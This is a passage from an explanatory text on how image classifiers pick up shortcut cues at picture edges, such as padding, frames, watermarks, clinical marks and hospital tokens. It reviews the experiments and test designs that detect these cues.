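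The effect of the seam is harder to isolate, because almost any new fill creates a seam. A tester can blend the photograph into the band. She can also compare two fill colours that differ equally in brightness from the edge of the photograph, only one of them a plausible sky blue. If the aeroplane score is much higher with the blue, the strength of the seam can't be the reason.

### How a network can respond to position

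A convolutional network adds its own padding inside its layers, however the image was prepared. Without padding, a 3 by 3 filter centred on an edge pixel would extend past the border. The usual solution is zero padding, which surrounds the input to each layer with zeros.

The zeros affect the results near the edge. Suppose a filter averages the nine pixels it covers, and every pixel in the picture has the value 1. In the middle, the output is 9/9 = 1. At an edge, three of the nine values are zeros, so the output is 6/9, or about 0.67. In a corner, it is 4/9, or about 0.44. Applying the same filter to this output gives about 0.56 at the edge, 0.89 one pixel further in, and 1 beyond that. The effect of the edge spreads inwards with each layer, so even a plain picture produces different values in different places.

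To test whether trained networks carry this information, Islam and colleagues kept networks trained on ImageNet classification fixed and trained only a small extra layer. The layer had to output the same map for every picture, one that grows steadily brighter from one side to the other. The correlation between the output and the correct map, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation, was 0.93 for a large ResNet and 0.74 for VGG16. The extra layer alone, working directly from the pixels, scored 0.01.

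Removing the zero padding from VGG16 reduced its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Part of this fall may be damage, since the network was trained with padding and then run without it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) later avoided this problem in *Position, Padding and Predictions* by training a small network separately with each kind of internal padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.22 with copied edge values, 0.21 with mirrored values and 0.20 with no padding.

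A network can therefore learn to treat plain blue at the top edge differently from plain blue in the middle, even if it trains only on square photographs that need no added border. So a strong reaction to edge pixels does not prove that a preparation program left an artefact in the data.

The 2021 paper also examines what happens when the surroundings of a picture carry no information about its class. The researchers pasted small CIFAR-10 pictures at random places on a large canvas that was black, white or the average colour, and trained a network for each colour. On a canvas three pictures wide and three high, every network classified about 82 or 83 percent correctly. On a canvas 13 by 13 pictures in size, the results differed a lot for networks without internal padding:

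| Canvas colour | With zero padding | Without internal padding |
|---|---|---|
| black | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| average colour | 80.5% | 48.7% |
| white | 79.7% | 24.9% |

Black pixels had the value zero in this experiment, so a black canvas worked much like extra zero padding. Islam and colleagues attribute the difficulty with the other colours to noisy signals at the border between picture and canvas. This is evidence that such a border can worsen a classifier's performance even when the surroundings are familiar and unrelated to any class.

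With ordinary zero padding, however, accuracy differed by only two points between canvas colours, even though the canvas was 169 times the area of the picture. The added border in the aeroplane test usually covered well under half of the input, so its colour alone probably caused little general disturbance. But class scores can change without affecting accuracy, and each of these networks had been trained on the canvas colour it was tested on.

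Position alone can't explain why sky blue and noise give different scores, because the network adds the same zeros in both cases. It could still affect how much a given fill matters. A tester can check this by moving the photograph up or down while keeping the fill the same. For a 500 by 333 photograph, she could put 43 rows of padding above and 14 below, then swap the two amounts. The aeroplane network was trained on both arrangements, so neither would be unfamiliar.

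### Which explanations does the aeroplane test exclude?

In the aeroplane test, noise lowered the aeroplane score for both target and non-target pictures, while sky blue lowered it slightly for aeroplanes and raised it for other pictures. The controls exclude some of the rival explanations and leave others open:

| Explanation | What counts for or against it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any new border lowers the score | Sky blue raised it for pictures without aeroplanes | Excluded as the full explanation |
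| Any new border weakens all scores | Noise lowered the score for pictures without aeroplanes | Unlikely |
| The fill raised another class, which pushed "aeroplane" down | The network had no softmax | Excluded |
| The photograph itself changed | Its pixels were the same with copied pixels, noise and plain colours | Excluded, except for the crop |
| The seam changed the score | The heatmaps reacted to seams, and no fill was matched for contrast | Open |
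| Internal padding changed the score | It was the same for every fill | Excluded as the cause of differences between fills |

The second row matters because the sky-blue results alone could reflect a general weakening of the scores. In a network of this kind, scores for absent objects are normally below zero, so weakening raises them toward zero, while it lowers the scores of real aeroplanes. Noise is less like the training borders than blue is, so under that explanation it should have weakened the scores more and raised those of the non-target pictures further, but Lapuschkin and colleagues found that it lowered them.

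Part of the fall in score with a noise border may still be due to the network's unfamiliarity with such images. The published results also don't show whether the cue is specific to aeroplanes, because Lapuschkin and colleagues report only the aeroplane score for the border test. Birds also appear against the sky, so if a blue border raised the bird score as much as the aeroplane score, the network would have learned a cue for things that fly. Anyone with the published network could check this by recording the scores for all twenty classes.

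### Affecting the score, changing the answer

A cue that passes all these controls affects the score. Whether the network needs the cue for its answer, or would give that answer because of the cue alone, depends on the cut-off. Suppose that a score above 0 means "aeroplane", and that a blue border adds 3 points:

| Picture | Score without the blue border | Score with it | What the border does |
|---|---|---|---|
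| clear photograph of an aeroplane | 4 | 7 | affects the score; the answer is "aeroplane" either way |
| distant aeroplane in haze | −1 | 2 | is needed for the right answer |
| bus | −6 | −3 | affects the score; the answer is "not an aeroplane" either way |
| blank grey square | −2 | 1 | suffices for "aeroplane" with no object present |

The border changes the score by the same amount in every row, so an average change of 3 points would not distinguish between the rows. To tell them apart, a tester has to count the answers that change. The share of correct "aeroplane" answers lost when the tester changes the border measures how often the cue is needed. Adding the border to pictures without aeroplanes, and counting the share whose answer switches to "aeroplane", measures how often the cue is enough.

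Removing the copyright tag from a photograph of a horse made the horse classifier miss the horse, so the tag was necessary for recognizing the horse in that photograph. Adding the tag to an image of a car on a meadow made the classifier label the car as a horse, so the tag was sufficient in that image. The border results for the aeroplane network show only that replacing the border affects the score.

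Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured all of these effects on the same task. They laid textures over CIFAR-10 pictures, with one texture assigned to each of the ten classes. They took existing networks, kept them fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output, varying how often the texture matched the object in training. They then tested four kinds of picture. The figures are averages over seven types of input to the classifier, one of which was the raw pixels:

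| Texture matches object in training | Correct when texture and object agree | Correct with the texture removed | Follows the texture when the object is mostly hidden | Follows the texture when it contradicts the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 62.7% | 48.0% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 35.6% | 83.7% | 85.5% |

When the texture had always matched, accuracy fell from 100 to 35.6 percent without it, so the classifiers needed the texture for roughly two thirds of their right answers. It was also enough to determine most answers when the object was barely visible. (The hidden-object pictures still contained a faint, blurred trace of the object, so this is not a perfect test of the texture alone.)

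With a 75 percent match, the texture determined 48 percent of the answers when the object was hidden but only 29.3 percent when the object contradicted it. Whether a cue is sufficient therefore depends on what else is in the picture. Putting a blue border around a bus is a demanding test because the bus is evidence against "aeroplane". A plain grey square in place of the bus would make the test easier and show how the border affects the score when the picture contains little other evidence.

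The top row serves as a control because the texture carried no information there. Removing it still raised accuracy by 8 points, presumably because it had been obscuring the object. In the 75 percent row, removing the texture takes away a cue but also gives a clearer view of the object, so the fall of 28.6 points may understate how much the classifiers depended on the cue.

A cue can also appear unnecessary because another cue supports the same classification. Suppose a hazy aeroplane contributes −1 to the score, and blue bands above and below it contribute 1.5 each, for a total of 2. Replacing either band with neutral grey leaves 0.5, which is still enough for "aeroplane", but replacing both lowers the score to −1 and changes the classification. Testing only one band at a time would therefore suggest that neither was necessary, so a tester should also replace suspected cues together.

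## Where else have the edges of pictures given away the label?

The aeroplane network learned from padding that its developers' program had added. In other datasets, the feature at the edge that gave away the label was already in the image files, as a frame, a watermark or a mark made in a clinic. *Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) presents image classifiers designed for quantum computers and for optical setups built from lenses. One of these classifiers recognised leopards largely by the edge of the photograph.

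### The dark line above the leopards

The photographs came from Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories, with about 40 to 800 pictures in each, gathered in September 2003 (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022, *Caltech 101*). Tongloy and Jomtarak used its ten largest object classes, among them aeroplanes, motorbikes, faces, hawksbill turtles and leopards. They trained on 2,644 pictures and tested on 300, with 30 from each class. A program cropped every picture to its central square and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels.

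The classifier was a quantum circuit simulated on an ordinary computer. It gives each of the ten classes a probability, which would be about a tenth for a picture with no information. For this kind of circuit, simple algebra divides the difference between the actual probability and that tenth exactly among the parts of the encoded picture. The resulting heatmap leaves out the portion that belongs to the picture's average colours, because it has no location.

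In the leopard pictures, the top row of pixels had a mean brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 in the other classes. A black frame explains the difference. The top row was not completely black, probably because shrinking the pictures mixed a thin frame with the photograph below it. A row that is 43 percent black and otherwise as bright as the row below would average 50.

Tongloy and Jomtarak measured how much of the net evidence lay in a ring two pixels wide at the edge of each picture. The ring contains 240 of the 1,024 pixels (32² − 28²), or 23 percent, but for the leopards it held a median of 89 percent of the net evidence.

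Net evidence can make the rest of the picture seem less important than it was, because positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the ring contributes 8 units, the leopard's spots 7 and the grass −6. The total is 9, so the ring's share is 8/9 (0.89), although the spots contributed almost as much as the ring. Editing the pictures gives better evidence of how much the classifier depended on the edge.

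### What happened when the ring was blank

Tongloy and Jomtarak replaced the ring in each test picture with that picture's own mean colour. Leopard accuracy fell to 10 percent, and accuracy over all ten classes fell from 62 to 47 percent. They do not give the leopards' accuracy before the change, but the other figures limit how much of the damage the leopards can account for:

| Test pictures | Correct before | Correct after | Lost |
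|---|---|---|---|
| all 300 | 186 | 141 | 45 |
| 30 leopards | at most 30 | 3 | at most 27 |
| 270 others | at least 156 | 138 | at least 18 |

Even if the classifier had at first recognised every leopard, no longer recognising 27 of them would explain only 9 points of the 15-point fall in accuracy. It must also have stopped recognising at least 18 pictures from the other nine classes, or about 7 percent of their total. If its accuracy on leopards had started at the average of 62 percent, it would have stopped recognising about 16 leopards and about 29 other pictures.

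Some of that wider loss probably came from losing useful content, since the ring can contain a turtle's flipper or the water below a boat. When Tongloy and Jomtarak later made maps for the training pictures, hawksbill turtles had the second-highest share of evidence in the ring, at 0.45.

Blanking pixels anywhere in a picture also lowers accuracy somewhat. In a separate experiment, Tongloy and Jomtarak set a random fifth of the pixels to the picture's mean colour, and the accuracy of a closely related circuit fell from 56.3 to 50.7 percent. That drop is near the minimum loss for the nine other classes, though scattered pixels are only a rough comparison for a solid ring.

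Accuracy on the leopard pictures probably fell much more than this, since the classifier still recognised only 3 of 30, but we would need to know how many it recognised to begin with to be sure. Tongloy and Jomtarak also report no insertion test. Drawing the same dark line across the top of the motorbike pictures would show whether the frame could make the classifier answer "leopard" when there is no leopard.

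### Trimming the frame away

To get rid of the frame, they trimmed 4 percent from each side of every picture and trained the same design again. The ring's median share of the leopard evidence fell from 0.89 to 0.17. It was 0.15 in a simulated classifier made of lenses and plates, which was also trained on trimmed pictures. Both are below 0.23, the share the ring would have if the evidence were spread evenly. The heatmaps now showed the evidence on the body and legs.

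The new training also used random crops, which cut each picture at slightly different places. The crops alone would have weakened the link between a dark top row and the label, so the experiment does not separate their effect from the trim's.

A run of the same design on trimmed pictures reached an overall accuracy of 63.7 percent, compared with 62 percent before, a difference well within the margin of error of about 5.5 points for 300 test pictures. These two scores alone would have given no reason to suspect that the earlier classifier was using a frame.

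The retrained classifiers still made mistakes, but some were easier to understand. For example, one classifier labeled a yellow biplane as a leopard. The evidence for that label lay on the plane's round marking and dark undercarriage, which is understandable because leopards have yellow and black spots.

Tongloy and Jomtarak noticed the frame in heatmaps of test pictures, measured it on the test set, used that measurement to choose the trim, and kept using the same test set. A trim chosen that way may suit those 300 pictures better than new ones, so they call their results on the trimmed pictures exploratory.

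They later looked for the frame in the training pictures and found it there too. In the leopard pictures, the top row had a brightness of 54, against 92 one row lower and 168 in the top row of the other classes, and the ring held a median 0.98 of the net evidence. This is good evidence that the frame appeared throughout the class, but it does not replace an untouched test set. They had none left because they had already used every picture in the ten classes.

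### Older warnings about Caltech-101

Researchers had worried about the collection's regularity for two decades. Ponce and colleagues (2006), in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, pointed out that its pictures have little clutter and that objects are rarely hidden. An algorithm that compares the layout of whole pictures may do well on such pictures but fail on less regular ones.

Ponce and colleagues demonstrated the regularity by averaging all the pictures in each class. A person could easily recognise many of the classes from these averages, which would have been nearly even blurs if the objects had appeared in many positions and poses. Averaging needs no classifier, and it can reveal a frame as well as a typical pose, because a dark line in the same place in every picture remains visible in the average.

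Someone had also rotated some of the Caltech-101 pictures before publishing them, which left empty triangles at the corners. A 300 by 200 pixel picture turned by 10 degrees needs a canvas of about 330 by 249 pixels, 27 percent of which is empty. If only some classes were rotated, a classifier can use the triangles to identify the class.

Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce warned about these corners in 2006, naming minarets as one affected class. The triangles have nothing to do with minarets but are a stable cue, so they can make recognition rates misleadingly high. The researchers' own method was likely to benefit from them because it divided a picture into smaller and smaller regions and counted the local features in each, which favours cues with a fixed position, as in the Fisher vector classifier. Cropping every picture to a rectangle that lies wholly inside the rotated photograph would remove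 the triangles, but also some of the scene.

### Frames and watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet has similar marks on a larger scale. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) used their method for ranking classes by how clearly the heatmaps separate. They found a grey border and a watermark on some pictures of mountain bikes, rounded corners on some pictures of stoles, and watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons.

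They then tested whether several of these marks affected VGG16. They pasted each mark onto every picture in a validation set of 100 classes and compared accuracy with and without it. The table gives the result for an ordinary network, to which they had applied no repair:

| Class | Mark | Position | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| carton | Chinese characters | centre | clear fall |
| carton | web domain | bottom right | weak |
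| garbage truck | watermark | bottom left | slight |
| stole | rounded corners | corners | little or none |

The marks at the edges did much less harm than the characters in the centre, likely in part because cropping during training removes many corner marks. As Anders and colleagues point out, the web domain also appears in many classes, so it is little help in identifying cartons. The rounded corners are small and occur in only a few pictures.

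The garbage truck result surprised the researchers because the heatmaps had shown strong relevance on the watermark. The watermark may help the network recognize trucks but be too weak to outweigh the other features in a picture of a dog. Removing it from the truck pictures would show whether the network can still recognize the trucks without it.

Accuracy over 100 classes also doesn't show which wrong labels the model chose. With 50 pictures per class, a fall from 80 to 75 percent means 250 more wrong answers. If most of them are "garbage truck", the watermark is acting as a cue for trucks, but if they are spread over many classes, it is probably just making the pictures harder to recognize.

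Anders and colleagues tested the mountain bike border differently, by changing signals inside the network. They trained a linear classifier to separate bordered pictures from unbordered ones, using the outputs of one VGG16 layer. This gave them a direction for "more border". They mixed that direction into the signals for every validation picture, and accuracy fell sharply.

The experiment shows that VGG16 responds to this direction, but the direction may encode more than the border. For example, every stole picture with rounded corners also shows the same person in the same blue stole, so a direction learned from those pictures can encode the stole as well as the corners. Editing the pixels avoids this problem. In the mountain bike pictures, a tester could replace only the grey border, using copied edge pixels or another plain colour.

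### Plasters and ink on skin photographs

Anders and colleagues also studied ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs in which colourful plasters lie beside some of the moles. The plasters appear only in the largest class, "melanocytic nevus", a harmless kind of mole. A network that learned to treat plasters as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer in a patient wearing one, and a doctor might act on that error.

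They started with a VGG16 trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the skin photographs, reaching 82.15 percent accuracy on pictures they had held back. Then they derived a direction for "plaster" and added it to the network's signals at three depths. These are the mean probabilities on the training pictures:

| Where they added the plaster direction | True diagnosis | "Harmless mole" |
|---|---|---|
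| nowhere | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| input pixels | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| layer 10 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

In the row for the input pixels, the change lowered the probabilities of both the true diagnosis and "harmless mole", so it disrupted the classification without pushing it towards "harmless". Someone who looked only at the true diagnosis would have seen its probability fall from 0.97 to 0.38 and might have wrongly attributed this to the plasters. At layers 4 and 10, the probability of "harmless mole" rose steeply, as it should if the direction represents something the network associates with that class.

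The columns cannot both be averages over the same pictures. "Harmless mole" is the true diagnosis for about half the collection, so if both columns covered all of it, a mean of 0.94 in the last column would put the true-diagnosis mean above 0.4. The true-diagnosis column presumably covers only pictures of other conditions.

Heatmaps for the direction at layer 10 were concentrated on the plasters, while those at layer 4 also covered some of the moles, so the layer 10 result is better evidence about plasters. It still doesn't show how often a real plaster changes a diagnosis, because the researchers chose how much to change the network's signals. Pasting photographed plasters beside cancers would test that directly.

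Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), writing in *JAMA Dermatology*, came closer to such a test with surgical ink. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so ink can become a sign of cancer in the training pictures. The researchers gave a commercial classifier pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink, and then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink:

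| Version of the picture | Harmless moles correctly cleared | Melanomas detected |
|---|---|---|
| no ink | 90 of 107 | 22 of 23 |
| ink around the mole | 49 of 107 | 23 of 23 |
| ink cropped away | 104 of 107 | 23 of 23 |

With ink in the pictures, the classifier identified 41 fewer harmless moles correctly and detected one more melanoma. If the ink had only made the pictures unfamiliar, the answers could have shifted in either direction, so the shift towards "melanoma" suggests that the classifier had learned that ink usually accompanies melanoma. The effect of cropping is harder to interpret. Cropped pictures gave better results than pictures that had never had ink, so removing ink cannot be the only effect. Cropping also enlarges the mole and removes the surrounding skin.

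Dark corners are another common artefact in these photographs. Dermatologists' magnifiers have a round field of view, and a circle that just fits inside a square picture leaves 1 − π/4, or 21 percent, of the picture outside the circle. Clinics that use different magnifiers and crop differently will produce different corners. The border replacement test works well for dark corners, because a tester can fill them with nearby skin colour without changing the mole, or add black corners to pictures that have none. Skin colour is a better fill than white or noise, which would leave the outline of the circle visible.

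### Which hospital took the X-ray?

The edge of a chest X-ray often reveals which hospital it came from, and the hospital can help predict the diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) studied X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2 percent of the NIH X-rays.

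The researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95 percent of the NIH pictures and 99.98 percent of those from Mount Sinai. One possible clue is the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient. Machines and software may also differ between hospitals in ways that affect the whole picture, in which case cleaning up the edges would not remove every clue.

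Knowing the hospital is surprisingly useful for "detecting" pneumonia. Take a rule that gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one and never looks at the lungs. Its AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. In the combined test set, about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from the NIH. For a rule with only two scores, the AUC is the mean of those shares:

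AUC = (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86

Zech and colleagues report 0.861 for this rule. Their network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

A lower score at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or labelling standards, so the researchers varied the link between hospital and disease. When they selected X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the training hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, performance improved at the training hospitals but not at Indiana. Because they had changed how much the hospital revealed about the disease, this is strong evidence that the network was using that information, though it does not show which pixels identified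 the hospital.

### Classifying pictures after removing the object

Covering the object can show whether the rest of the picture gives away the label. Maguolo and Nanni (2021), in *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, blacked out the centre of every X-ray, which hid most of the lungs. They trained classifiers on the outer part and got similar results to those with the lungs visible. Researchers had often taken X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and the comparison X-rays from others, so anything that identified the collection also indicated whether an X-ray came from a COVID-19 patient.

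The shoulders, tubes and edge of the diaphragm visible in the outer part of a chest X-ray may all indicate how ill the patient is. So even if a model classifies X-rays correctly with the lungs removed, the remaining cues aren't necessarily all artefacts.

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a small area that looked blank from each picture in several collections, including Caltech-101. The areas were too small for a person to recognise the object, but classification using only these areas was better than chance in every collection tested. A blank patch of wall can differ between classes in brightness, colour or camera noise.

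A classifier can score above chance on blank patches and still get most of them wrong. With 300 pictures in ten equal classes, guessing gets 30 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A classifier that got 45 right from blank patches would be almost three standard deviations above chance, so the patches would very probably contain a real signal. But that is 15 percent accuracy, which could account for only a small part of a 72 percent score on whole pictures.

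The covering itself must not give away the label. If a tester cuts out each aeroplane along its outline, the hole is shaped like an aeroplane. Tongloy and Jomtarak found this problem when they deleted the pixels with the most evidence for the true class and trained a new classifier on what was left. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent, even with 70 percent of the pixels deleted. They then gave a simple classifier only the pattern of deleted pixels, and it classified 90 to 98 percent of the test pictures correctly. When they deleted pixels at random instead, its accuracy was 10 or 11 percent, which is chance. The black patch over the lungs should therefore have the same shape, size and position in every X-ray.

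The experiments with lungless X-rays and blank patches both test the dataset, because they involve training a new classifier. To test an existing classifier, we have to give it the altered pictures without retraining it.

Here are four invented classifiers for a balanced yes-or-no task, in which guessing is right half the time. Each picture has an informative object and an informative border, and for simplicity the altered pictures do not confuse the classifiers in any other way:

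| What the classifier uses | Whole picture | Object covered | Border replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| object only | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| border only | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| either one is enough | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| needs both | 95% | 50% | 50% |

If a classifier keeps its score when the object is covered, the surroundings are enough for it. If its score falls when the border changes, the border was contributing, provided the new fill didn't cause the drop. Either result can occur without the other. A classifier that can rely on either the object or the border alone keeps its score when the border changes, so a border test alone would miss its reliance on the border. A classifier that needs both fails when the object is covered, even though it depends on the border as much as a classifier that uses only the border.

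Covering the object with an unfamiliar fill can lower accuracy by itself, but it is much less likely to keep accuracy high by chance. High accuracy with the object covered is therefore harder to dismiss than a drop, as long as the fill is the same for every class and little of the object shows around it.

Tongloy and Jomtarak changed the border of the leopard pictures and left the middle alone. The fall to 3 of 30 fits a classifier that used only the border, but also one that needed both the border and the spots. Keeping the border and filling the middle of every test picture with its mean colour would help to distinguish the two. If the original classifier still labelled the pictures "leopard", the border alone would be enough to produce that label.

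## Do models pretrained without labels also rely on such cues?

Many developers now start with an encoder, a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of pictures without class labels, instead of training a whole network on their own labelled pictures. The encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation. Developers can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on the representations of their own pictures.

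Pretraining without labels makes shortcut cues harder to trace. An encoder that represents lettering strongly and wheels weakly passes that imbalance on to every classifier built on it, and the people who build those classifiers may never see the pictures it learned from. The encoder also has no class scores to compare. Until someone chooses a task, it isn't clear which cues are shortcuts, since lettering is an artefact for a truck classifier but is exactly what a program for reading shop signs needs.

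Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such cues in four encoders in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). All four use the ResNet-50 design, and the three general-purpose ones, SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP, date from 2020 and 2021. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to give similar representations to two versions of the same picture, cropped and coloured differently. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on medical pictures and their captions.

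### Explaining a similarity instead of a class score

LRP normally starts from a class score, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained the similarity between two pictures instead. They measured similarity with the dot product, which multiplies the two representations number by number and adds up the results. Their method, BiLRP, makes an LRP heatmap for each number in each representation and then multiplies the heatmaps of the two pictures:

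BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) × LRP(Φ_k(x′))

Here Φ_k(x) is the k-th number in the representation of picture x, and the multiplication pairs every region of one picture with every region of the other. Suppose two photographs of trucks have the representations (3, 1) and (2, 2). Their similarity is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. If LRP traces the first number to a logo in both pictures and the second to the wheels, the logos account for 6 of the 8 units of similarity and the wheels for 2.

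### A logo in the corner

For two photographs of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came largely from a textual logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. To find out whether this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each encoder to tell apart eight ImageNet classes of truck. They then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test pictures. For comparison, they included a ResNet-50 that had learned from class labels:

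| Encoder | Correct on original pictures | Correct with the logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

With the logo, the CLIP classifier got 78 pictures wrong and labelled 43 of them (55.1 percent) as garbage trucks. If the errors had been spread evenly over eight classes, about 10 would have had that label. The other encoders lost less than a point on the same altered pictures, so the logo can't have hidden much of the trucks.

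Kauffmann and colleagues then removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text. They did this in an early layer by deleting feature maps, each of which is the output of one filter across the whole picture:

| Feature maps removed | Original pictures | With the logo added |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| 10 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
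| 20 | 81.2% | 81.2% |

After five maps were removed, the logo made the classifier get only one more picture wrong. Removing 20 maps also damaged features that the classifier needed. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute part of CLIP's high accuracy on the original pictures to the logo, but that accuracy did not fall when they removed the text-sensitive maps. The logo could therefore mislead the classifier, but the classifier seems to have needed it for few, if any, of its correct answers.

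This logo was at the edge of the picture but was part of the image file, and the study did not test padding. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored the logo because it was far from the centre. Both encoders were trained to match random crops of the same image, and a corner that appears in only one of two crops does not help match them. Wide bands of padding would appear in more crops than a small logo, so the encoders might not ignore them.

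### X-ray marks, anglers and fine noise

In the X-ray experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues also found a cue near the edge. They trained a classifier on top of PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19. All the COVID-19 X-rays came from one online collection, while most of the others came from an older NIH collection. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, was 88.6 percent. But among the test X-rays without COVID-19, the classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 from the online collection and none of the 45 from the NIH.

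BiLRP traced the similarity between COVID-19 pictures to text-like annotations. In the classifier's own heatmaps, marks in the upper right corner counted as evidence against COVID-19. The researchers don't report removing these marks, so other differences between the two collections may have contributed.

In the fish pictures, the cue was a person, often an angler holding the catch. CLIP responded to faces, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins to bodies. Kauffmann and colleagues compared accuracy on pictures with and without people, across 16 classes of fish:

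| Encoder | All pictures | With people | Without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |
| trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |

Every encoder did worse on both groups than on the whole set, which couldn't happen if the researchers had only split the pictures in two. They had also reweighted the pictures with people so that no class dominated, which must account for some of the fall. On the pictures without people, the network trained with labels lost 4.3 points, more than any of the others, so these figures don't show that training without labels makes a network more dependent on anglers. The errors on the pictures with people are better evidence of this. More than 70 percent of SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' errors went to the six classes in which people were most common, compared with 55.4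 percent for the network trained with labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues also examined programs that detect manufacturing defects after learning only from pictures of flawless products. One of them, D2Neighbors, compares pictures pixel by pixel and reports a defect if a new picture differs too much from the flawless ones. Heatmaps showed that it also responded to fine noise across the whole picture. When the researchers switched to a resizing method that smooths this noise, the share of defects it missed rose from 4 to 26 percent. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every picture, in training as well as testing, raised the score to 0.93. As with the aeroplane padding, the fault depended on how the pictures were prepared, but a border test would have missed most of it because the noise was everywhere.

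### Does the cue come from the encoder or from the new task?

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to the encoders' training methods than to the data. Training CLIP to match pictures with text, for example, rewards it for detecting lettering. But CLIP was also trained on different pictures from the other encoders, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

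How much a classifier relies on such cues also depends on the labelled pictures used to train it for the new task. It has no basis for connecting logos with garbage trucks unless they appear together in those pictures. The texture experiment by Park and colleagues isolates this effect because its encoders, which included the vision transformers DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, made the texture available to the classifiers and stayed the same throughout. On test pictures where texture and object disagreed, average accuracy was 56.9 percent when the texture had matched the object only at chance in the classifier's training pictures, and 11.4 percent when it had always matched.

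An encoder that starts out relatively free of a shortcut can also learn it later. Park and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on pictures whose textures matched the label only at chance, and these networks got 30.5 percent of the pictures with conflicting textures right. After one more pass through training pictures whose textures revealed the label, this fell to 4.7 percent.

CLIP can also classify without labelled pictures, by comparing a picture with sentences such as "a photo of a truck" and choosing the closest. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared this approach with linear classifiers trained on the representations of CLIP vision transformers. The sentence-based approach was less vulnerable to spurious correlations, as expected if the labelled pictures cause part of the problem. It did worse when pictures contained words and when class names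 were ambiguous, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

Dreyer and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on a version of CLIP for skin photographs. When they made the pictures redder, its accuracy fell from 80.5 to 59.9 percent on melanomas but rose from 68.1 to 82.8 percent on other conditions. This suggests that the classifier used redness as evidence against melanoma, since merely damaging the pictures would probably have lowered both figures.

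### Do larger models or more data help?

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 publicly available CLIP-type models, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one test, CelebA, the models must identify a person's hair colour, and gender is the misleading cue. In another, UrbanCars, they must decide whether a car is a city or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, can point to the wrong answer.

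For these two tests, the researchers measured accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cues that a model handled worst. They then calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
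| amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition, but size was almost unrelated to how well models handled two misleading cues. In comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model did 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars on average, but it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, so this is hardly a trend. Size helped most when the background and the accompanying object both matched the car (a correlation of 0.52) and least when neither did (0.16). Larger models may therefore be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

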